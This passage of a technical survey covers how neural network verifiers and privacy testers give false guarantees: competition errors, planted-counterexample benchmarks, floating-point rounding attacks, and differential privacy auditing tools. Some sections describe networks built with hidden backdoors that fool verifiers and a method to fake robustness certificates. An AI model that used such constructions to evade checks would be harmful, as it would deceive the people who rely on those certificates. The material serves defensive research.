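| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
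| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts include both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer explains that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples, which would account for most of its 955 wrong answers. An invalid counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof, because anyone can detect it by running the network once.

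In the published totals for 2025, each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its number of wrong answers rose when the organizers accepted near misses. The additional errors were therefore all claimed proofs. Some of those proofs may have been valid for the original property, which is why the organizers changed the rule.

SobolBox is a special case because it doesn't try to prove that a property holds. It samples many inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs for violations. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

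Penalties for wrong answers can outweigh many correct ones. In 2026, one set of problems concerned small networks that classify sentences, for instance to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 problems correctly but got 86 wrong, which left it with −3,270 points, and it received a score of zero for the set.

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in 3,108 solved problems. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one recorded error.

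### False proofs that nobody contradicts

A false proof counts as correct in the competition if no tool finds a counterexample. This happened in 2023 with a set of problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. The verifier Marabou reported that every property held, and no other tool found a violation. Marabou's answers later turned out to be unreliable because of problems with an external solver it used.

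One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 networks that each encode a random logical formula, and 50 of the formulas have a solution. Each network has a counterexample only if its formula has a solution. In 2026, SuperSimple got 14 of these problems wrong and CORA got one wrong. The organizers still score them through counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers instead.

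*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is another kind of test with known answers. It uses small networks trained to misclassify particular inputs that are hard to find. The inputs need to be hard to find because verifiers usually search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, so an easy counterexample would never test the code that constructs proofs.

The training has two conflicting goals. The network must assign the wrong class to a planted input near the edge of the permitted region but classify the other inputs in that region correctly. Zhou and colleagues stop training the network to increase the wrong class's lead on the planted input once it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the input easier to find. They also train each network on the 300 most recent attempts to find a counterexample. In their tests, training on only the latest attempt produced no hidden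 counterexamples.

They then ran much stronger searches and kept only the planted inputs that these searches missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also added 260 ordinary problems so that a developer cannot assume every property is false.

### The bugs that the benchmark exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on problems with hidden counterexamples, and three of them gave false proofs. On one network with nine such problems, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN gave false proofs for all nine in one mode and six in another. NeuralSAT did so for nine in one mode and three in another. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for all ten problems on a network with a different activation function, and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. PyRAT gave none, though it could not handle the transformers.

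The errors of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library both use to calculate bounds on a network's outputs. The bug affected networks with average pooling, which slides a small window across an image and replaces the pixels in it with their average. The library's code was correct only if the window moved by its own width at each step. In the test networks the window moved by a different amount, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

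Comparing these two verifiers would not have exposed the bug, because they shared the library. Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence if they rely on the same code. In 2026, SuperSimple also used auto_LiRPA.

Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. The 2024 version gave no false proofs in the tests, but it no longer supported vision transformers.

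The 2026 competition included a new 60-problem version of the benchmark, proposed by the $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN team. NeuralSAT got eight problems wrong and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN got one wrong. However, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so the planted inputs were no longer well hidden from the best tools. Zhou and colleagues had anticipated this and recommended training new networks against stronger searches as they appear.

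A verifier can also pass the benchmark despite a serious bug. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the calculated ranges inside the network. On the four networks they used, the benchmark revealed the fault only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. In another test, they made the verifiers skip some of the smaller cases that a problem is divided into, and no false proof appeared until at least 38% of the cases were skipped.

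The planted inputs are so close to the edge of the region that shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes them. Smaller faults probably went unnoticed because the problems are hard. Even a broken verifier often runs out of time before it completes a proof, so it produces no false guarantee.

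## Rounding errors in neural network verification

A verifier without logic errors can still issue false certificates, because most verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic and computers round. Rounding caused errors in the noise and the sums in privacy software, and it affects verification in two places.

Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. First, a program that calculates a certified radius rounds after every step, so the radius can come out slightly too large. Second, a verifier usually proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds many sums to calculate each score. If the winning class leads by a billionth in exact arithmetic, rounding can put another class ahead. The certificate is then false for the deployed program, even though the proof about the exact network is correct.

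Rounding also differs between machines, because they add the same numbers in different orders. In double precision, for example, $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ gives $2^{53}$, but $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ gives $2^{53} + 2$. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different scores on a CPU and a GPU.

Murray lists $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in both places. All six have taken part in the verification competition described in the previous section.

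### Images that a verifier barely certifies

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier. To check whether a network is robust at an image, MIPVerify solves an optimization problem to find the permitted change that leaves the correct class with the smallest lead. If this lead is positive, the network is robust at that image. The commercial solver Gurobi does the optimization in double precision and does not guarantee an exact answer.

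Jia and Rinard trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to be robust to changes in each pixel of up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. From each dataset they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified, and darkened each one until MIPVerify only just certified it. At that point the correct class's smallest lead over any other class is close to zero, so a rounding error may be enough to reverse it.

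They then searched for a permitted change that flipped the running network's prediction. They repeated this search for five standard ways of computing a network's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and found a counterexample in 82 of the resulting 320 cases.

| How the program computes the layers | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
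| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its 64 cases. The 238 cases without a counterexample do not show that the certificates were true. In some, for example, the verifier ran out of time before Jia and Rinard could get close enough to the point where its answer changes.

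CROWN, an incomplete verifier that calculates conservative bounds on a network's scores, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, for which rounding mattered. Its conservative bounds therefore kept rounding errors from causing false certifications in this test.

### Radii that come out too large

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) left the images unchanged and examined the largest radius a certifier would accept for each one.

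They started with linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add a constant $b$ and decide by the sign of the result. For these, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest input with a different prediction:

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, a classifier has two weights of 1, and the score $w \cdot x + b$ is 1. The length of the weight vector is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, which the computer stores as 1.41. It calculates a certified radius of 1/1.41, or 0.709, but the correct radius is about 0.707. A change to the input of length 0.708 can flip the prediction, so the certificate is false.

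Testing for this requires measuring the length of a change, and that calculation also involves rounding. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes by two standards. The weak standard counts a change if ordinary software calculates a length within the certified radius, even if the true length is slightly greater. The strong standard requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the radius. Only the strong standard proves that a certificate is false, but the weak one is relevant to systems that check distances with ordinary software.

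| Classifier | Success rate, weak | Success rate, strong |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Tiny network, certified by $\beta$-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, certified with Gurobi | 15.83% | Not tested |

For the digit pairs, they found at least one such change for 44 of the 45 classifiers under the weak standard and for 11 under the strong one. For the neural networks, they found changed images that flipped the prediction, calculated each one's distance from the original, and ran the verifier to check whether the network was robust at that distance. The verifier using Gurobi wrongly reported that the network was robust for 1,531 of 9,671 images. On a second network, trained with only positive weights in its hidden layer,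 it did so for 5,108 of 8,406 images, or about 61%.

Jia and Rinard's attack and Jin and colleagues' attack both target certificates with almost no slack. Jia and Rinard chose an image for which a fixed radius barely held. Jin and colleagues chose a radius that barely held for a given image, and they consider their attack stronger because it works on unmodified test images. Most certificates for ordinary images at a standard radius have slack far larger than the rounding error. These results mean that an ordinary network's certificate can be wrong by a tiny distance, which rarely matters by accident, but an attacker who can choose the input can search for one where it does.

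### Safety margins and interval arithmetic

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. The errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from about $10^{-13}$ to about 1,000. The largest came from a linear classifier with up to 1,000 inputs, each in the billions, and equally extreme weights. Jin and colleagues report that subtracting 0.1 from the computed radius would still leave some classifiers open to attack.

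Interval arithmetic instead calculates the margin that each computation needs. The program replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. After each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the correct result always lies between them. In the three-digit example, the length of the weight vector is between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius is between 0.704 and 0.710. The program certifies the lower bound, 0.704, which is valid.

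When Jin and colleagues calculated the radii of their random linear classifiers in this way, their attack's success rate fell to zero under both standards. They also proved more generally that if a certification formula is sound for real numbers and every operation in it has an interval version, the lower end of the final interval is a sound radius. The verifier PyRAT uses this method.

The proof covers the certifier's calculation, but the deployed network still rounds when it classifies a nearby input. A verifier that ignores this rounding may calculate a radius that is correct for a network without rounding but not for the deployed one. A guarantee for the deployed network also requires bounds on its rounding errors at every input within the radius.

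### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are small, but someone who chooses the weights can make the errors as large as they like. This matters when a company or regulator uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network built to exploit the way rounding errors depend on the order of addition. In double precision, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct answer, 2020. The network contains a similar sum. The deployed program calculates it correctly, but the verifier's solver loses the small number and treats part of the network as permanently switched off, so the verifier analyzes a network that behaves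 quite differently from the real one.

They used this to hide a backdoor in a robust MNIST classifier. Slightly changing one corner pixel makes the altered network output the digit after the one it would have predicted. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were either already misclassified or could be made so by changing each pixel by at most 0.1, the same figure as for the original classifier. The correct figure was 100%, because the backdoor works on every image and needs a change of only about 0.05.

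The flaw was not specific to Gurobi, since MIPVerify also failed on simpler networks of this kind with two other solvers. In preliminary tests, the researchers tried other verifiers on the network with the backdoor:

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurify | Certified all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Certified 180 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
| RefinePoly | Certified 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

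All of these certificates were false. RefinePoly's errors are the most surprising, because it builds on DeepPoly, which was designed to account for floating-point errors. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with the same kind of optimization that MIPVerify uses. A fourth verifier, ReluVal, which calculates with intervals, could not process the network with the backdoor but gave the right answer for a simpler one. Zombori and colleagues still doubted that its code was fully reliable, because it widens intervals by a fixed constant instead of the amount each operation requires.

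They also found a defense that takes little computation, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This hardly affects ordinary networks, and the MNIST classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%. The backdoor depends on two large numbers canceling exactly, so even a tiny change disrupts it. In about half the cases the backdoor stops working, and in the rest it still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

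A user should then deploy the altered network, because the alteration may have disabled a backdoor that still works in the original. The defense works only against this construction, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

CROWN had rejected all the darkened images, but it also failed on a network with specially chosen weights. To save time, verifiers often merge several layers of a network into one by combining their weights. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors differ from those of a program that runs the layers one by one. Jia and Rinard built a network whose prediction depends on this difference. CROWN certified it, but they found counterexamples for all five ways of running it.

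### Backdoors that depend on the machine

In 2025, Szász and colleagues built neural networks with backdoors triggered by the computing environment. As Murray recounts, these backdoors respond to features such as the numerical precision or the order of summation. The same network can therefore behave well on the machine where someone tests it but assign the same input to a different class on another. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

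Careful rounding inside the verifier does not prevent this. Slides by the car supplier Continental (2026) show why, using the sum from the beginning of this section.

| Order of addition | Computed sum | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 4$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53} + 2$ | Exactly $2^{53} + 2$ |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, $2^{53} + 2$, as interval arithmetic guarantees. But the second interval does not contain $2^{53}$, which is what a computer gets if it adds the numbers in the first order. A verifier that uses the second order can therefore prove a statement that is true of the network in exact arithmetic but false when some machines run it. If the rest of the network amplifies the difference of 2, the prediction can change completely.

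A verifier has to cover either every order of operations and precision that the deployed program might use, or one fixed program that the user promises to run. The slides introduce two verifiers of the first type, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to Continental, they are the only ones that can bound the effects of these backdoors. The developers were still preparing a publication in February 2026.

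Certificates for a network from an untrusted source are much weaker evidence than certificates for a network that the user trained. A verifier that ignores rounding can certify an untrusted network that fails on every input, whereas rounding can usually change only the borderline cases for a network the user trained. A machine-checked proof about real numbers does not solve the problem, since Murray found false certificates even from a certifier that had such a proof.

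### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is also exposed to rounding errors, even though it treats the underlying classifier as a black box and only counts its votes. The method adds noise to the input, and rounding makes some noisy values possible for one input but impossible for another, as also happens in privacy software.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses rounding errors to construct a false certificate for a classifier whose input is a single number. The underlying classifier assigns a noisy value to the first class if it looks like the sum of 210/255, or about 0.82, and some noise, and to the second class otherwise. With a noise level of 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, practically every copy of 0.82 was assigned to the first class, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. At an input of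 0, only 46% of the copies were assigned to the first class, so the smoothed classifier's output was the second class. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, well within the certified radius.

The error of 0.44 is enormous compared with the rounding that caused it. The proof of randomized smoothing relies on two nearby inputs having mostly the same noisy copies, which can fail for images in floating point. For most pixel values, there is a value at most 2/255 away for which at least 1% of the noisy results of the first are impossible. If this applies to half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most

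$$0.99^{1536} \approx 0.0000002.$$

Even among 100,000 copies, the chance that any of them could have come from the neighboring image is then only about 2%. A classifier that can detect the difference may therefore vote one way on nearly all copies of the first image and the other way on nearly all those of the second.

Voráček and Hein constructed such a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they sorted into two groups. The standard procedure certified every image at a radius of 3, but each had a counterexample within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use this method to fake certificates for a test set it knows in advance, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

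The evidence for false certificates on ordinary smoothed classifiers is much weaker. Jin and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 21.11% on MNIST, although the certificates allowed a failure probability of only 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suggested two reasons for the high rates. Jin and colleagues appear to have counted a simple majority as a success, and a close vote can go the wrong way by chance. They also tried many changes to each image, which makes a chance success more likely.

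### Smoothing with exact probabilities

Voráček and Hein propose a repair that changes how the program draws a noisy image. Digital images store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the program also rounds every noisy pixel to a whole number within a fixed range, the pixel can take only finitely many values. The program can calculate the probability of each value as precisely as necessary, then use random whole numbers to draw the noisy pixel without ever adding floating-point noise to the image.

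This rounding becomes part of the underlying classifier, so the original proof still applies. The theorem allows any underlying classifier whose answer does not depend on earlier inputs, even one with rounding errors in its scores. In the one-input example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, which is less than the distance to the counterexample.

The repair adds almost no time if the program uses the same 100,000 noise samples for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds without the repair, 9.87 seconds with the repair and shared noise, and 31.7 seconds with the repair and fresh noise for each image. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the corresponding times were 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds. Sharing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample can affect many images at once.

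On trained classifiers, the standard and new procedures certified nearly the same number of images. At a noise level of 0.5, for example, each correctly classified and certified 50.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. This suggests that the standard procedure worked well for these classifiers, but does not prove that its certificates were true.

For inputs that are not whole numbers, the program can either calculate separate probabilities for each input, which is slow, or round the input to the nearest point on a fine grid and subtract the distance it moved from the radius. For a CIFAR-10 image and a grid spacing of 1/1,000, the rounding reduces the radius by at most about 0.03.

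### Verifiers for the deployed program

The most direct way to account for a network's own rounding is to verify its code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) took this approach, testing eight general-purpose C verification tools on 912 problems. In the basic setup, the tool ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 problems, running out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. A third tool, PeSCo, gave 10 false proofs. The networks were small, with at most 170,000 parameters.

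Murray published a much faster method in 2026, which extends the Lipschitz check from the first section. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, so the method keeps the constant $L$ of the exact network and adds a separate allowance $D$ for rounding. In simplified form, it certifies a prediction at radius $r$ if

$$\text{margin}(x) > L \cdot r + D,$$

where $D$ limits the effect of rounding at $x$ and at every other input within the radius. In the earlier example, the winning score leads by 1.5 and $L$ is 3. At a radius of 0.4, the product is 1.2, so the program can certify the prediction only if $D$ is below 0.3. It also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the computer to store.

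Making the program sound in this way also makes it reject more images. To reduce these rejections, Murray runs the network at high precision before deployment and measures how far its values differ from the exact ones, which allows a smaller $D$. The results below compare the program with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. They show the percentage of test images that each program certified and the network classified correctly, first for exact arithmetic and then for 32-bit floating point, a common format for neural networks.

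| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The 32-bit figures favor GPUPoly because Murray modified the program to count only part of the rounding error. The original 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of the five datasets. GPUPoly also had an easier task, since it had to cover only a smaller, box-shaped region around each image. It loses so many certificates because it adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the network, whereas Murray's method adds one allowance to the final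 margin.

In double precision, neither program lost any certificates. With 16-bit numbers, which many AI chips use to save time and memory, neither could certify anything. Murray's program took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, plus up to 91 seconds once per network to calculate $L$. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

Murray's guarantee still requires the computer to follow the standard rules for floating-point rounding. The method does not yet cover the merged operations and other shortcuts that special-purpose chips and optimized libraries sometimes use. It also does not yet cover networks with smooth activation functions, whose calculation involves further rounding.

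### Networks that avoid rounding

Engineers can avoid having to bound rounding errors by designing a network in which those errors cannot affect the result. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the values passed between layers to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are 0.5 for weights and 0.25 for values, every correct sum of products is a multiple of 0.125. As long as the computer's error is below 0.0625, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.125 gives the exact answer. The order of addition then doesn't matter, and the verifier and the deployed program calculate the same result.

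Binarized networks take this idea to the extreme by restricting each neuron to two values. A verifier can then translate the network into a logical formula and use solvers developed for such formulas. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these networks suit safety-critical tasks because they keep much of the computational capacity of ordinary ones. But Jia and Rinard noted that researchers knew much less about robust training for coarse networks than for ordinary ones.

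Exact verification of ordinary floating-point networks is possible in principle, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that, if the number of exponent bits is fixed, the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, though the running time may still be impractical.

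## How the errors were found

Most of the false theorems were found when someone read a proof closely and then built a small example on which the theorem fails. The examples needed only two queries for the sparse vector technique, one parameter for Adam, one random path for barrier functions and three states for robust Markov decision processes. Finding an error in the proof was not enough, because a theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, as was largely the case for AMSGrad.

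It is a warning sign when a proof never uses one of the algorithm's safeguards. Lee and Clifton's proof never used the algorithm's limit, but Chen, Xiao and colleagues took this to mean that they could drop the limit. Lyu and colleagues found the mistake in a published refutation by noticing that its argument would also prove claims known to be false.

Researchers found programming errors in other ways. Backpropagation Clipping's reported epsilon looked suspiciously low, and an audit showed that the true value was higher. Ganev and colleagues found the faults in PATE-GAN's code while trying to reproduce its results. Tobler and colleagues reported GloRo's bugs in the paper that presented their own formally verified certifier. Verifying a certifier requires its developers to state what each step must guarantee, which draws attention to steps that guarantee too little, such as GloRo's power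 iteration.

*Robustness and testing* describes how the developers of a private database system combined several of these methods. By reading their code, they found that a repair for rounding errors could make small groups appear in the results more often than the stated delta allows. The system keeps very small groups hidden by publishing some results only if a noisy count reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 16 and the repair rounds counts to multiples of 2, a noisy count of 15.3 becomes 16 and the result is published.

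A statistical test caught another error, in a function that calculated averages by dividing a noisy sum by the exact number of records. The developers had changed the noise in the sum, which gave the average the wrong sensitivity. After they fixed this, Alex Kulesza found that the published algorithm they had followed was not private either. Suppose one dataset contains a single 0 and its neighbor contains two 0s. Both averages are 0, but dividing by 2 instead of 1 halves the noise. This makes a result very close to 0 twice as likely for the second dataset, whatever the claimed epsilon. The guarantee is therefore false at least for every epsilon below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

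### Years until correction

The table shows when each guarantee or method appeared and when someone published the fault.

| Guarantee or method | Appeared | Fault published | Years | Original author among the finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation Clipping | 2022 | 2022 | Under 1 | No |
| Sparse vector technique, Stoddard and colleagues | 2014 | 2015 | Under 1 | Yes |
| AMSGrad's proof | 2018 | 2019 | 1 | No |
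| Robust constrained MDPs | 2024 | 2026 | 2 | Yes |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2019 | 2022 | 3 | No |
| Stochastic barrier functions | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | Yes |
| Adam's regret bound | 2014 | 2018 | 4 | No |
| GloRo's code | 2021 | 2025 | 4 | No |
| Sparse vector technique, Roth's notes | 2011 | 2016 | 5 | No |
| PATE-GAN's first code release | 2019 | 2024 | 5 | No |
| DP-SGD with shuffled batches | 2016 | 2024 | 8 | No |
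| SafeOpt with constant error bars | 2015 | 2024 | 9 | No |

In three of the twelve cases, researchers helped refute their own theorem, each time within three years. Others found the faults in the AMSGrad and Backpropagation Clipping guarantees, but the original researchers accepted the corrections and worked on repairs.

The two longest delays involve correct theorems that people used outside their conditions. The mismatch in DP-SGD was known all along, but eight years passed before anyone proved how large its effect on epsilon could be. The table includes only errors that someone has found, so it probably makes correction look faster than it is.

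Publishing a fault does not always stop others from repeating it. Mironov showed in 2012 that rounding makes textbook Laplace noise leak private information. A decade later, three newer libraries still leaked information because of rounding, as Desfontaines explains.

### StatDP

To show that a program violates differential privacy, a tester needs two neighboring datasets and a set of outputs whose probability differs between them by more than the guarantee allows. Researchers have written several programs that search for such a combination.

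Ding, Wang and colleagues introduced StatDP in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018). They describe it as the first program to generate counterexamples for faulty private algorithms. StatDP picks its inputs, each a list of five or ten query answers, from a few patterns that cover the typical ways one person can change the answers: one rises and the rest fall, half rise and half fall, or all rise together. If the algorithm has other settings, such as a threshold, StatDP analyzes the code to find values that keep the noise small and make the algorithm take different branches before and after the change.

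StatDP then runs the algorithm 100,000 times on each input and compares many possible sets of outputs, such as "nine answers are below the threshold" or "the result is less than 1". It keeps the most suspicious combination of inputs and outputs and tests it on 500,000 new runs per dataset. It needs new runs because the most suspicious of many candidates can look that way by chance.

Suppose the claimed epsilon is 1, and the chosen outputs occur 1,000 times on one dataset and 200 times on the other. StatDP keeps each of the 1,000 occurrences with probability $1/e$, which leaves about 368. If the claim were true, the expected number left would be no higher than the expected number on the other dataset. StatDP then uses a standard statistical test to calculate how likely a gap as large as 368 to 200 would be by chance.

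StatDP rejected the four faulty sparse vector variants, which date from 2011 to 2015, and no test took more than 23 seconds. These errors were already public, so the experiment shows how quickly a developer could have found them. For Lee and Clifton's version with one "above" answer and a claimed epsilon of 0.2, StatDP found evidence of violations up to an epsilon of about 0.3, close to the true value of 0.35. Roth's version was the hardest to reject because its violations are rare.

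A test can also miss a bug at some settings. Ding and colleagues wrote a program that adds noise of scale $\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. StatDP rejected the program at claimed epsilons of 0.2 and 0.7. At 1.5, the mistake adds more noise than necessary, so the program does not violate the claimed guarantee.

### DP-Sniper and Delta-Siege

StatDP can only find violations in the kinds of output sets that its developers thought of. *DP-Sniper* (Bichsel, Steffen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a machine learning classifier to choose the output set. As *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains, the classifier estimates how likely it is that a given output came from the first of two datasets rather than the second. DP-Sniper collects the outputs that the classifier rates most likely to have come from the first dataset, and calculates a lower bound on epsilon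 from how often they occur with each dataset. A separate search program supplies the pairs of datasets.

The method needs many runs. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) tested it with a few hundred runs or fewer, and in most settings the typical lower bound was negative and so gave no information. For a program with a true epsilon of 32, the highest bound was 3.12. With so few runs, the chosen settings could not have produced a bound near 32, even for a program with no privacy.

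StatDP and DP-Sniper test for violations with a delta of zero. Tools that extended them to nonzero deltas fixed either epsilon or delta and searched for a violation of that one claim. *Group and Attack* (2023) introduced Delta-Siege, which relies on the fact that many pairs of epsilon and delta produce exactly the same program. For example, the classical formula for Gaussian noise gives the same amount of noise for an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001 as for an epsilon of 0.64 and a delta of 0.01. The program is supposed to satisfy both guarantees, so Delta-Siege can look for a violation of whichever is easier to refute.

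This idea works with existing ways of choosing datasets and outputs. Delta-Siege found vulnerabilities in most of the privacy frameworks its developers tested, including several previously unreported ones, and did better than earlier tools in 84% of cases. Its results also help developers trace a violation to its cause.

### DP-Auditorium

Google researchers combined several methods in one library, which Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Auditorium*, describe. One part of the library proposes pairs of datasets. It can go through a fixed grid, pick pairs at random, or use the results so far to predict which pair will reveal the largest leak. The other part compares the outputs. The simplest tester counts how often each output occurs. Another trains a classifier to guess which dataset an output came from, then measures the classifier's accuracy on new outputs. This gives a lower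 bound on

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A],$$

where $A$ is the set of outputs that the classifier assigns to $D$. If the bound is higher than the claimed delta, the guarantee is false. Two more testers, called Rényi and MMD, use other measures of the difference between the two output distributions.

Kong and colleagues first gave the testers pairs of datasets on which each faulty program was known to leak. The table shows how many of ten attempts detected the leak with 500,000 samples. In each cell, the first number is for a claimed epsilon of 0.01 and the second for a claimed epsilon of 1.

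| Faulty program | Counting | Classifier | Rényi | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average using the exact number of records | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Same, but with noise set from a noisy count | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sparse vector, Roth's notes | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sparse vector, Lee and Clifton | – | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sparse vector, Stoddard and colleagues | – | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
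| Sparse vector, Chen, Xiao and colleagues | – | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

None of the testers detected the leak in Roth's version, which StatDP had rejected. When the library had to find the dataset pairs itself, it detected no leak in any of the four sparse vector variants within the limit of 50 pairs. Kong and colleagues ran that search only at an epsilon of 0.01, where the testers had failed even when given pairs known to reveal a leak.

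The testers never flagged a program that was actually private, but the researchers twice thought one had. They believed Lee and Clifton's version was private at the claimed epsilon until the classifier rejected it. A tester also rejected a program for averages that they had written and thought was correct. They had spent the full privacy budget twice, once on the sum and once on the count.

### Limits of testing

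If a program fails one of these tests, it is almost certainly not private, but a program that passes may still leak. Kong and colleagues deliberately reduced the noise in a private training program, and their Rényi tester detected the change only when the noise was at most 60% of the correct amount. Ding and colleagues describe a program that outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.00012 on one dataset and never on a neighboring dataset, so no finite epsilon is valid for it. In 100,000 runs on the first dataset, the program would output 1 about 12 times, but at an epsilon of 1, StatDP ignores sets of outputs that occur fewer than about 270 times.

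In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove that when delta is zero, no finite number of runs is enough to test whether a program is private if the tester can choose any dataset and see the outputs but knows nothing else about how the program works. The tester should accept private programs and reject those that are clearly not private, each with a probability of at least two thirds. If a program printed a patient's name once in a billion runs, for instance, a million runs would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing this. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves a similar limit for testers that only try to refute a guarantee, not confirm it.

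Allowing a positive delta makes testing possible, because the tester can then ignore leaks that are rare enough. But the number of runs needed per dataset grows roughly as $1/\delta^2$. For a delta of $10^{-8}$, which Gilbert and McMillan consider typical, the tester needs about $10^{16}$ runs per dataset, and there are usually far too many datasets to test them all.

They also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. A tester must reject a program that narrowly misses the claimed guarantee. If the guarantee is strong, such a program still produces nearly the same outputs on neighboring datasets, so the tester needs many runs to detect a difference. A few runs can therefore confirm only a weak guarantee.

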